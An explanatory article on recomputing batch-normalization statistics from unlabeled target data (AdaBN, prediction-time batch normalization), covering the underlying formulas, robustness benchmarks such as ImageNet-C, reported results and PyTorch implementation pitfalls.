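# Recomputing batch-normalization statistics on unlabeled target data

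## What does a batch-normalization layer store, and why can new data make it wrong?

Batch normalization is a step inside many neural networks that rescales the numbers passing from one layer to the next to keep their average and spread steady. During training, the network saves an average and a spread for each of its internal signals, then uses those saved numbers afterwards. They may no longer fit if the new images differ from the training images, for example because they come from another scanner or were taken in worse weather. One remedy, called recalibration, is to replace the saved numbers, wholly or partly, with numbers computed from the new images. This takes little computation, needs no labels (the correct answers that training images carry), and leaves every learned weight unchanged.

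### Channels, activations and the formula

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. A filter slides across the layer's input, and at every position it multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. These sums form a grid called a feature map or channel, and each sum is called an activation. Channels in the first layers tend to respond to edges and colors, while those in deeper layers tend to respond to more abstract patterns. A layer often has hundreds of channels.

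Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that treats each channel separately. It gathers the channel's activations from all positions of all images in the current training batch and computes their mean μ and variance σ². With 32 images and a feature map of 56 by 56 positions, 100,352 numbers go into each mean. The layer then transforms every activation x in two steps:

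x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ · x̂ + β

The first step standardizes the activation, so that the channel has mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The second step multiplies by a scale γ and adds an offset β, which *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2020) calls the affine parameters. Training adjusts both along with the other weights. Without them, the channel would always have mean 0 and variance 1, which would restrict what the layer can output. If training set γ to the channel's original standard deviation and β to its original mean, the layer would pass the activations on unchanged.

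Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization to speed up training. When the weights of an early layer change, the inputs of every later layer change too, and they wanted to keep those inputs steadier. With batch normalization, a higher learning rate and some other adjustments, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps.

### Batch statistics in training, saved averages afterwards

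During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch, and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce error) accounts for how they depend on the weights. If it treated the mean as a constant, it could increase an offset just before the normalization, but subtracting the new mean would cancel the increase. The error would stay the same, and the next step would increase the offset again. In early experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy's model diverged when they computed the statistics outside the gradient step.

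Batch statistics make the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output at test time to depend only on the input, so after training the layer switches to a fixed mean and variance that describe the training data as a whole. With both fixed, the layer reduces to one multiplication and one addition per channel.

The original recipe obtains the fixed numbers by running many training batches through the finished network and averaging their statistics. Deep-learning libraries usually do something cheaper and keep an exponential running average, which they update at every training step:

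saved μ ← (1 − λ) · saved μ + λ · batch μ

saved σ² ← (1 − λ) · saved σ² + λ · batch σ²

Papers differ on which term λ multiplies. Huang and colleagues apply it to the new batch, as above, but *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021) applies it to the old average, so its setting of 0.9 is 0.1 in this notation. At that setting, a batch from 22 steps ago counts about a tenth as much as the latest one. The saved statistics therefore reflect the last few dozen batches, during which the weights kept changing.

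Wu and Johnson measured how much this lag increases error. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, with very large batches of 8,192 images. At epoch 30 of 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its error was 52.8% with the running averages. Recomputing the statistics from 1,000 training images, with the same weights, reduced the error to 39.4%. By the end of training, the two errors were nearly equal, at 24.0% and 23.8%. When the layer normalized over only two images at a time, however, the finished network still had 35.5% error with running averages and 32.0% with recomputed statistics.

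In a trained network with ordinary batch sizes, the saved statistics usually describe the training data fairly well, so a failure on new images is unlikely to come from inaccurate averaging. The statistics also matter a great deal, since changing them alone moved the error by 13 percentage points at epoch 30.

For each channel, the layer stores four numbers: γ, β, a mean and a variance. Gradient descent sets γ and β using labels. The saved mean and variance come from averaging activations, and Wu and Johnson stress that gradient descent neither uses nor updates them. Anyone with a trained network and some unlabeled images can therefore recompute the mean and variance.

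### One channel under a shift

The source data are the labeled data on which a network was trained, and the source statistics are the means and variances saved from them. The target data are unlabeled data from another distribution, on which the network must now predict. The target statistics are the corresponding means and variances, estimated from target inputs. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) presents AdaBN, a method that estimates the target statistics over the whole available target set.

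Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the source data. In the target images, a change such as lower contrast with more haze turns every activation x into 0.5x + 3. The target mean is then 0.5 · 2 + 3 = 4, and the target standard deviation is 0.5. An activation that would have been 3 is now 4.5. Before the shift, the layer standardized it to (3 − 2) / 1 = 1, and training fit the weights of all later layers to values like that. The layer now produces (4.5 − 2) / 1 = 2.5 if it uses the source statistics, but (4.5 − 4) / 0.5 = 1, the same as before, if it uses the target statistics.

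| Activation before the shift | Standardized before the shift | Activation after the shift | Standardized with source statistics | Standardized with target statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Normalized with the source statistics, the channel now has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. This matters because most networks follow the normalization with a function that sets all negative numbers to zero. Suppose the activations follow a bell curve, γ is 1 and β is 0. Before the shift, the function set about half of the channel's values to zero. After the shift, zero lies four standard deviations below the mean, so almost every value passes through, and the channel no longer distinguishes positions by being zero at some of them. The next layer receives these wrong values, which can make its own saved statistics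 wrong as well. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) describes zero mean and unit variance as an assumption on which all downstream layers depend.

In this example, the target statistics restore the old values exactly because the entire shift consists of one scaling and one offset, which is rarely true of real shifts.

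### Kinds of shift

Distributions can differ in several ways, and the differences matter for what a new mean and variance can repair. Write x for an input, y for its label, and p_s and p_t for probabilities in the source and target data. Under covariate shift the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not: p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x), while p_s(y | x) = p_t(y | x). A photograph of a dog in fog is still a photograph of a dog. (Ioffe and Szegedy used the phrase "internal covariate shift" for something else, the drift of a layer's inputs during training.)

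Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, p_s(y) ≠ p_t(y). If a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs is used in a kennel, any channel that responds more strongly to dogs than to cats will have a higher mean, even if the dogs look like those in the training data. We therefore can't tell from a changed mean alone whether the images look different or the class frequencies have changed.

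A systematic shift changes all inputs in a batch in the same way, as 0.5x + 3 did in the example. Schneider and colleagues give realistic cases: slides from a different acquisition system, dirt building up on a factory camera, or a car driving through a sandstorm. In each case the same disturbance persists over many inputs, which gives the network time to gather statistics about it. By contrast, *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) describes two situations in which the change is not uniform. Different parts of an image may change differently, for example when a black border covers only the edges, or different images may change differently, so that no single correction suits them all.

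*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Natural shifts come from how people collected the data and can't be written as a formula. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disputed that the two kinds are so separate. In their experiments, training on artificially distorted images cut a ResNet-50's error on artistic renditions of objects from 63.9% to 53.2%, though similar techniques did little to reduce error on photographs of storefronts from another country. Success on one kind of shift is at best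 weak evidence of success on the other, so a method needs results on both.

### The test sets

Much of the evidence about recalibration comes from variants of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Three of the test sets below are synthetic.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity, making 75 distorted versions of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes.

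*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) introduced Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the texture of each ImageNet image with the style of a randomly chosen painting while largely keeping the shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet included the right class in its top five guesses for only 16.4% of these images, compared with 92.9% of ordinary ones.

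The other four consist of images that nobody distorted for the purpose:

- ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected them by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. A later analysis attributed much of that fall to statistical bias in how they selected the images, and put the remainder at 3.6 points.
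- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, among them paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and tattoos. The original ImageNet instructions had told annotators to leave such pictures out.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs in 200 classes that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong. For dragonflies they began with 81,413 images and ended with 80. The difficulty is thus of a peculiar kind, since it comes from selecting images against one type of network.
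- ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs that paid volunteers took in their own homes. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, assigned each object a random rotation, background and viewpoint. It has 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet, and on those the performance of leading classifiers dropped by 40 to 45%.

These sets have stayed in use for years: *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) still relied on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

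### Mean corruption error

Results on most of these sets are plain accuracies or error rates. ImageNet-C has its own measure, the mean corruption error or mCE. Some corruptions are simply harder than others (fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does), and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to keep the hard ones from dominating the average. They therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. For a corruption c, let E(s, c) be a network's error rate at severity s. Its corruption error is

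CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, which papers report as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. A standard ResNet-50 scores 76.7, with a corruption error of 57 for brightness and 89 for glass blur. Because the mCE is relative to AlexNet and is not an error rate, it can exceed 100, as it does for SqueezeNet, a small network that scores 104.4. A ten-point fall means that a network's errors have dropped by a tenth of AlexNet's, averaged over the corruptions, not that its accuracy has risen by ten percentage points.

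## How are the statistics recomputed, and who proposed it?

Li and colleagues proposed AdaBN in 2016, after a pilot experiment on whether the statistics differ from one collection of images to another. They took a classifier trained on ImageNet and ran it on pictures of the same classes from Caltech-256, a research dataset, and from the Bing image search engine. Each batch held 64 images from one collection. For a given layer, they joined the means and variances of all its channels over the batch into one list. A linear classifier separated the Caltech-256 lists from the Bing lists almost perfectly. When they plotted the lists in two dimensions, the two collections formed separate clusters in both a shallow layer and a deep one.

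They concluded that correcting the output layer alone would not be enough. They also hypothesized that a network's weights store what it has learned about labels, while its normalization statistics store what is particular to a domain, meaning one source of data such as a camera or a website. If so, replacing the statistics would adapt the network to a new domain and preserve its knowledge of the classes. The pilot experiment shows that the statistics contain information about the domain, but it does not show that the weights contain none. The statistics also contain some information about labels, because a change in class frequencies changes the means.

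### The AdaBN algorithm

AdaBN starts from a trained network and a set of unlabeled target images. For each channel, it works as follows:

1. Collect the channel's activations over all target images.
2. Compute their mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t.
3. When predicting, output y = γ · (x − μ_t) / σ_t + β, with the γ and β from training.

The activations of a large image set do not fit in memory at once, so Li and colleagues update the mean and variance as the images come in. Wu and Johnson, who recomputed statistics on source data, give a formula for combining k batches of equal size with means μ_i and variances σ_i²:

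μ = average of μ_i

σ² = average of (μ_i² + σ_i²) − μ²

Li and colleagues also considered matching the correlations between channels, as an existing method called CORAL does for a network's last layer. They decided against it because the method would need to invert the correlation matrix, which is impossible when a batch contains fewer images than a layer has features, as is usually the case. Inverting a matrix for every layer would also require a lot of computation.

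### Why the layers go in forward order

A layer's activations depend on how earlier layers normalized theirs, so it is a mistake to run the target images through the unchanged network, record every layer's statistics, and then replace them all at once.

In the earlier example, the channel's output on target images has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 under the source statistics, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the target statistics. Suppose the next layer multiplies this output by 3 and normalizes again. In the unchanged network, we would record a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for the second layer's activations. But once the first layer uses its target statistics, those activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Normalizing them with the recorded statistics gives a mean of (0 − 6) / 1.5 = −4. The second layer's source statistics were already 0 and 3, so keeping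 them would have normalized the activations correctly.

Wu and Johnson describe a procedure that avoids this error. It computes the statistics of the first normalization layer over all the images and fixes them, then runs the images through again to compute those of the second layer, and so on. Each new layer requires another run through all the earlier ones, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth. A network with 50 such layers needs 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 layer computations per image instead of 50.

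An approximation that takes less computation is to run each batch through the whole network once, normalizing every layer by that batch's own statistics, and combine the recorded statistics afterwards. Each layer then receives inputs that the previous layers have normalized to roughly the right mean and variance. The approximation is poor for small batches because errors in one layer's statistics accumulate in later layers. Wu and Johnson tested this on a network trained with normalization over two images at a time. Recomputing the statistics on 10,000 images reduced the error to 32.0% only with batches of 100 or more. The error was 32.3% with batches of 10 and 34.4% with batches of 2.

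### The first results were mostly modest

Li and colleagues first tested AdaBN on Office-31, a set of 4,652 images in 31 classes from three domains: Amazon, a digital SLR camera (DSLR) and a webcam. They fine-tuned Inception-BN, an early batch-normalized network, on one domain and measured its accuracy on another.

| Source → target | Source statistics (%) | AdaBN (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
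| Amazon → webcam | 70.3 | 74.2 | +3.9 |
| Amazon → DSLR | 70.5 | 73.1 | +2.6 |
| DSLR → webcam | 94.3 | 95.7 | +1.4 |
| Webcam → DSLR | 100 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 60.1 | 59.8 | −0.3 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 57.9 | 57.4 | −0.5 |
| Average | 75.5 | 76.7 | +1.2 |

Accuracy fell slightly in three of the six pairs, including both with Amazon as the target. It also fell, from 60.2% to 59.3%, when the training set combined the DSLR and webcam images and the target was Amazon. CORAL alone averaged 76.3% across the six pairs, and the two methods together averaged 77.2%.

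Li and colleagues called these results state of the art. The absolute numbers were, but in large part because of the network they started from. They recommended comparing each method's improvement over its own baseline, since several competing methods used the older AlexNet. By that measure, AdaBN gained 1.2 points, less than the 2.8 points that a competitor, DAN, added to AlexNet (from 70.1% to 72.9%), though a weaker network may be easier to improve. AdaBN's advantage was that it needed no further training and had no settings to tune.

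The second test used the full Caltech-256 and Bing collections, with about 31,000 and 122,000 images in 256 categories. Average accuracy rose from 49.9% to 51.7%, almost entirely because accuracy from Bing to Caltech-256 rose from 64.6% to 68.1%. Accuracy from Caltech-256 to Bing only went from 35.1% to 35.2%. Li and colleagues suggested that the Bing images were too varied and noisy for the method to help much. Adding CORAL here lowered the average to 51.2%.

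The gains were much larger on a practical task, finding clouds in satellite images. Li and colleagues trained a network on images from the GF2 satellite and tested it on images from two others with different sensors and resolutions. They measured mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over the classes. AdaBN raised the score from 38.95% to 64.50% on the GF1 satellite and from 14.54% to 29.66% on Tianhui. A change of sensor alters every image in a similar way, so it is much closer to a systematic shift than the difference between Caltech-256 and Bing. However, Li and colleagues used their own dataset and did not compare AdaBN with any other adaptation method on it, and the score below 30% on Tianhui leaves most of the problem unsolved.

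They also varied the amount of target data. Statistics from a single batch of 64 target images gave better accuracy than the source statistics on both the Amazon-to-webcam and Bing-to-Caltech-256 transfers.

### Normalizing each batch by its own statistics

AdaBN requires target images to be collected before the network makes predictions. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, instead considered large services that receive inputs continuously. These services often receive thousands of inputs per second and group them into batches, because their hardware processes hundreds of inputs together more efficiently than one by one. Each batch gives the service a small unlabeled sample of current data a few milliseconds before it makes its predictions, which is enough time to compute means and variances but not to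 retrain the network.

Nado and colleagues formalize the setting as batches of t inputs drawn independently from an unknown target distribution, with the network predicting all t labels together. In prediction-time batch normalization, every normalization layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch, as in training, and recomputes them for the next batch. Each layer normalizes the batch before passing it on, so the statistics are automatically computed in the right order.

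In their experiments, batches of about 100 inputs were enough, and larger ones helped only slightly. They tested the method mainly on corrupted images, where it reduced errors substantially. They were interested in confidence calibration as well as accuracy. Schneider and colleagues studied the same idea at the same time.

AdaBN fixes the statistics before predicting, whereas prediction-time batch normalization, the method of Nado and colleagues, never fixes them. This difference matters more than the one Nado and colleagues draw, which is that AdaBN needs the entire target domain, because a single batch was enough for AdaBN to improve on the source statistics.

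### Whole target set, current batch or running average

An intermediate option is to keep updating the running average from training as target batches arrive, and to normalize with the updated values. This requires no target data beforehand and can follow a gradual change, such as dirt building up on a lens. But early predictions use a mixture of source and target statistics. If each new batch contributes a tenth of the updated average, the source statistics still have about 35% of the weight after ten target batches.

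| | Whole target set (AdaBN) | Current batch (prediction-time) | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target data needed before the first prediction | A representative sample, ideally the full set | One batch, preferably 100 inputs or more | None, since it starts from the source statistics |
| What a prediction depends on besides its own input | The images used for estimation | All other inputs in the batch | Earlier inputs and their order |
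| Extra computation | One pass over the sample, then none | Means and variances at every layer, for every batch | The same, plus a small update |
| Works for single inputs | Yes, after estimation | Generally not | Poorly, as each update is noisy |

Once AdaBN's statistics are fixed, the prediction for an image does not depend on the other images in the batch, which is the property Ioffe and Szegedy wanted at test time. The evaluation of AdaBN is still not fully independent of the test set, because Li and colleagues estimated the statistics from the same target images they used to measure accuracy.

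All three take little compute compared with training. Wu and Johnson estimated that recomputing the statistics from 10,000 images after every epoch would add 0.5% to the compute needed to train on ImageNet. Fixed statistics also let engineers merge the normalization into the weights of the preceding convolution, which they often do in deployment to save time. Prediction-time batch normalization rules this out because its statistics change with every batch. A merged network no longer has separate statistics to replace, so recalibrating it requires the original version.

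### Implementation

Deep-learning libraries let the user switch a normalization layer between its behavior during training (training mode) and its behavior afterwards (evaluation mode). AdaBN, in the approximate version that makes one pass through the network, comes to this:

```
recalibrate(network, target_batches):
    set the whole network to evaluation mode
    for each batch-normalization layer:
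        set this layer to training mode
        reset its saved mean, variance and batch counter
        set its momentum so that all batches count equally
    with gradients switched off:
        for each batch in target_batches:
            run the network on the batch and ignore the output
    restore the momentum settings
    set the whole network to evaluation mode
```

Prediction-time batch normalization only requires setting the normalization layers to training mode, leaving everything else in evaluation mode, and keeping the outputs.

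PyTorch, a widely used library, has a function, update_bn, that does nearly the same as the pseudocode. It is meant for recomputing statistics on training data, but it performs recalibration if the user passes in target images. However, PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.swa_utils* shows that the function sets the whole network to training mode, which also switches on dropout. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest, which keeps the mean unchanged but not the variance. If a channel has mean 2 and variance 1, dropping half of its activations and doubling the others raises the variance to 6. A normalization layer that receives this channel would save a variance of 6 and then divide by far too large a number once dropout is off again. The pseudocode avoids this by changing the mode of the normalization layers only.

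Facebook's *Source code for fvcore.nn.precise_bn* implements the recomputation that Wu and Johnson studied. It updates only normalization layers that are already in training mode, so the user chooses which ones to update. According to its documentation, running it also alters any other layers that change during a forward pass.

The momentum setting, λ in the running average, causes several mistakes. Libraries and papers differ on which term it multiplies. PyTorch's default of 0.1 is equivalent to MindSpore's default of 0.9, so copying 0.9 into PyTorch gives statistics that come almost entirely from the last batch. The PyTorch default is also unsuitable for a short recalibration. If the target mean is 4 and the user resets the saved mean to 0 and runs ten batches, the saved mean will reach only about 2.6.

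Setting the momentum to None in PyTorch gives a simple average over batches. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, each new batch then gets a weight of one divided by the number of batches the layer has counted so far, including training batches. After 100,000 training steps, a target batch would have almost no effect unless the user first resets the counter.

PyTorch normalizes with the biased variance estimate, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values m, but saves the unbiased estimate, which divides by m − 1. This confused a user in the forum thread *Running Variance update in torch.nn.functional.batch_norm*. For the values −1, −1 and 1, the biased variance is 0.889 and the unbiased one is 1.333. The difference is negligible in most convolutional layers, where m counts every position in every image and can exceed 100,000. It matters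 when a layer has one value per image and the batch is small. With two images, the unbiased estimate is twice the biased one.

Averaging the variances of separate batches, as update_bn does, can cause a larger error because it leaves out the differences between the batch means. Suppose one batch has mean 0, another has mean 4, and both have variance 1. The average variance is 1, but the variance of all the values together is 5. Wu and Johnson found that the choice of formula made little difference for randomly drawn training images. Target images are often stored in folders by date, patient or camera, so it is safer to shuffle them first. Facebook's code computes the variance of all the values together and gives larger batches more weight, so a last batch of four images counts less than a full one.

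Prediction-time batch normalization is easy to get wrong in PyTorch. In training mode, PyTorch updates the saved statistics with every batch, even without computing gradients, so an evaluation run can silently change the network. Wu and Johnson found published code that had in effect trained on its validation set this way, whether by accident or on purpose. Turning off the track_running_stats option, seemingly the obvious way to switch to batch statistics, has no effect on an already trained network in evaluation mode, because the layer keeps using its saved mean and variance until the user deletes both.

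### Earlier and parallel uses

Wu and Johnson credit Li and colleagues with the idea of recomputing statistics on a target domain, but researchers have recomputed them for other reasons too. One is weight averaging, in which the final network's weights are the average of the weights from several points late in training. No training batch has passed through this averaged network, so it has no valid statistics. The usual remedy is to compute them in one pass over the training data, which is what PyTorch's update_bn does. Rounding a network's weights to fewer bits for faster computation also changes its activations, and several groups have corrected for that by recomputing the statistics. In reinforcement learning, a network has to act while it is still learning, so its running averages are often out of date. The developers of ELF OpenGo, a Go-playing program, reported a noticeable improvement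 after recomputing them. All these uses correct for a change in the network rather than the change in data that recalibration addresses.

Using the current batch's statistics at test time was already common in few-shot learning before the 2020 work on robustness. In few-shot learning, a network has to recognize new classes from a handful of labeled examples. Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *TaskNorm*, trace the practice to MAML, a 2017 method that trains a network so that a few gradient steps adapt it to a new task. MAML normalizes the unlabeled test images of each task by their own statistics. Bronskill and colleagues call this transductive batch normalization, where "transductive" means that a prediction may draw on other test inputs. *Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (2021) notes that most such methods came to rely on it.

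Bronskill and colleagues measured the effect of transductive batch normalization on MAML, using a test with five new handwritten characters and one labeled example of each. MAML reached 98.4% accuracy with transductive batch normalization and 20.1%, no better than guessing, with running averages from training. When they gave the transductive version its test images one at a time, its accuracy dropped to 21.6%. They complain that papers rarely mentioned the use of other test images, which made comparisons between methods unfair. These networks had used transductive batch normalization throughout training, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much an ordinary classifier would gain from it.

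Some object detectors first pick out hundreds of candidate regions in an image and then classify each one, so a single image supplies enough regions to compute a batch mean and variance. Wu and Johnson trained such a detector with one image per processor and scored it by average precision, which measures how well it finds and locates objects. It scored 30.7 with saved statistics and 41.5 with statistics from the regions of the test image. They attribute the gap to training, where the shared statistics carried information between regions of the same image and the detector came to depend on it. When they shuffled regions between processors during training to prevent this, the detector scored 41.7 with its saved statistics.

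## How much accuracy does it recover on synthetic corruptions?

Recalibration recovers about a third of the accuracy that a standard ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet-C. The network classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly but only 39.2% of corrupted ones, and using target statistics raises its accuracy on the corrupted images to 50.7%. Burns and Steinhardt found that recalibration recovered half of the loss on CIFAR-10-C, raising accuracy on corrupted images from 72.3% to 83.6%, compared with 94.8% on clean images. The gains depend on how many target images supply the statistics and whether those images all have the same corruption.

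### Three studies from 2020

Until 2020, research on adapting networks to new domains and research on corruption benchmarks had little contact. Schneider and colleagues applied recalibration to ImageNet-C, treating each of its 75 combinations of corruption and severity as a separate target domain. They took the ResNet-50 from torchvision, PyTorch's collection of pretrained vision networks, computed target statistics from all 50,000 images of a domain, and measured accuracy on the same images. The mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2. (AlexNet gets about 79% of the corrupted images wrong, so a gain of 11.5 points in accuracy becomes one of 14.5 points in mCE.)

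The same test on 25 torchvision networks of different designs used statistics from 2,000 images at a time. The mean corruption error (mCE) fell in every family of networks, typically by about 10 points.

Robust networks gained too, although they had already been trained on distorted images. AugMix, for example, trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, and DeepAugment alters images by passing them through other networks with perturbed weights. A ResNet-50 trained with both went from 53.6 to 45.4, which was the best ImageNet-C result for that architecture at the time.

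| Training of the ResNet-50 | mCE with source statistics | mCE with target statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| Stylized images | 69.3 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| Adversarial noise and stylized images | 60.7 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 |

Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.28 with prediction-time batch normalization, using batches of 100 images and a ResNet-50 they had trained themselves. To their knowledge, no other network had done as well without extra data augmentation or changes to its training. They also tested the method on a network that predicts clicks on online advertisements, simulating a shift by replacing input features with random values. As they randomized more features, performance declined more slowly with prediction-time statistics.

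The third study, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), used far less target data. It drew 32 random images from each combination of corruption and severity, computed the statistics once, and kept them fixed for the whole test. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7% for the torchvision ResNet-50, and by 5.4 to 10.1 points for five other networks. On CIFAR-10-C, the gains for eight networks ranged from 4.8 to 10.9 points. On CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes, they ranged from 4.2 to 13.3 points.

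### Why the figures differ

| Study | Source of the target statistics | ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | All 50,000 images | 39.2 → 50.7 | 76.7 → 62.2 |
| Benz and colleagues | One fixed set of 32 images | 39.2 → 48.7 | 76.7 → 64.9 |
| Nado and colleagues | Each batch of 100 images | – | 60.3 after |
| Burns and Steinhardt | All target images | 38.1 → 46.9 | – |

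The number of images explains most of the gap between the top two rows. When Schneider and colleagues used 32 images and gave the source statistics almost no weight, they got an mCE of 64.5, close to the 64.9 that Benz and colleagues got.

Batch size cannot explain the lower figure from Nado and colleagues, since batches of 100 should give a slightly higher mCE than the full set. They used all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including four that the benchmark's creators set aside for tuning and most studies leave out. Based on the error rates that Schneider and colleagues report for those four, including them would lower the Schneider result from 62.2 to about 61.7. The rest of the difference probably comes from the network, which was trained with a different recipe.

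Burns and Steinhardt also used the torchvision ResNet-50, with access to all the target images, but gained only 8.8 points, which is harder to explain. Their accuracy before recalibration was also a point lower than in the other studies, so some detail of the processing may have differed. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

### Which corruptions benefit

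The most detailed recent results come from *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026). They tested a large network, WideResNet-28-10, on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, using 10,000 images for each. They recomputed the normalization statistics on each batch of 200 images. Mean accuracy rose by 12.2 points, from 73.5% to 85.6%. The gain was 3.5 points at the lowest severity and 23.1 points at the highest. In the hardest case, severe impulse noise (random black and white pixels), accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7%.

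Noise benefits most on both benchmarks, but the order of the other families differs:

| Corruption family | Gain on ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 (points) | Gain on CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28-10 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 14.9 | 25.9 |
| Blur | 9.2 | 14.4 |
| Weather | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| Digital | 12.8 | 7.3 |

Schneider and colleagues found that the ResNet-50's error fell on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy dropped slightly in 7 of the 75 cases, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that had barely affected the network before recomputation.

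Benz and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, directly on particular corruptions to estimate how much room for improvement remains. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise of medium severity, an ordinary ResNet-20 had 33.4% accuracy. Recalibration raised this to 62.3%, about half of the way to the 87.6% reached by training on the noise itself. For brightness, the ordinary network was already at 90.4%, just over a point below the one trained on that corruption, and recalibration lowered it to 82.6%. The size of this loss may be partly due to estimating the statistics from only 32 images. ResNet-20 also gained the least from recalibration of the eight networks they tested.

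### How many target images it takes

Schneider and colleagues varied the number of images from which they computed the statistics. With no source statistics mixed in, they needed about 8 images to do better than the unadapted ResNet-50. Their detailed results include a series of runs in which the source statistics counted for only one imaginary image, which is close to no mixing once the batch has 8 or more real ones:

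| Target images | mCE | Share of the full 14.5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.1 | Worse than no recalibration |
| 8 | 71.6 | 35% |
| 16 | 66.8 | 68% |
| 32 | 64.5 | 84% |
| 64 | 63.3 | 92% |
| 128 | 62.8 | 96% |
| 512 | 62.4 | 99% |

Schneider and colleagues describe the curve as converging after 16 to 32 images. That is roughly right, but going from 32 to 128 still lowers the mCE by 1.7 points, so collecting a hundred images is worthwhile where it is easy. With fewer than 8 images, using target statistics alone performs worse than not adapting, but mixing in the source statistics makes even a single image useful.

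The number of images needed to improve on the source statistics depends on how badly those statistics fit the target data. Benz and colleagues found that two images were enough for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C under Gaussian noise. Noise hurts CIFAR networks more than any other corruption, so even a poor estimate of the target statistics helped. Accuracy levelled off at around 32 images. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested six corruptions at medium and high severity. Accuracy was 68.5% without recomputing the statistics, 82.3% with batches of 32, 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512.

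### Confidence calibration

Networks tend to become overconfident on corrupted images, meaning their accuracy falls further than the probabilities they assign to their answers. Confidence calibration, which is unrelated to recalibration, is how well those probabilities match how often the network is right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

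ECE = Σ (n_i / n) · |accuracy_i − confidence_i|

Here n_i is the number of predictions in bin i and n is the total. If a network is 80% confident on a group of images and gets 60% of them right, the gap for that group is 20 points. Lower is better, but a low ECE does not make a network useful. A network that guesses at random among ten classes with 10% confidence each time has an ECE of about zero. Nado and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), which penalizes wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence.

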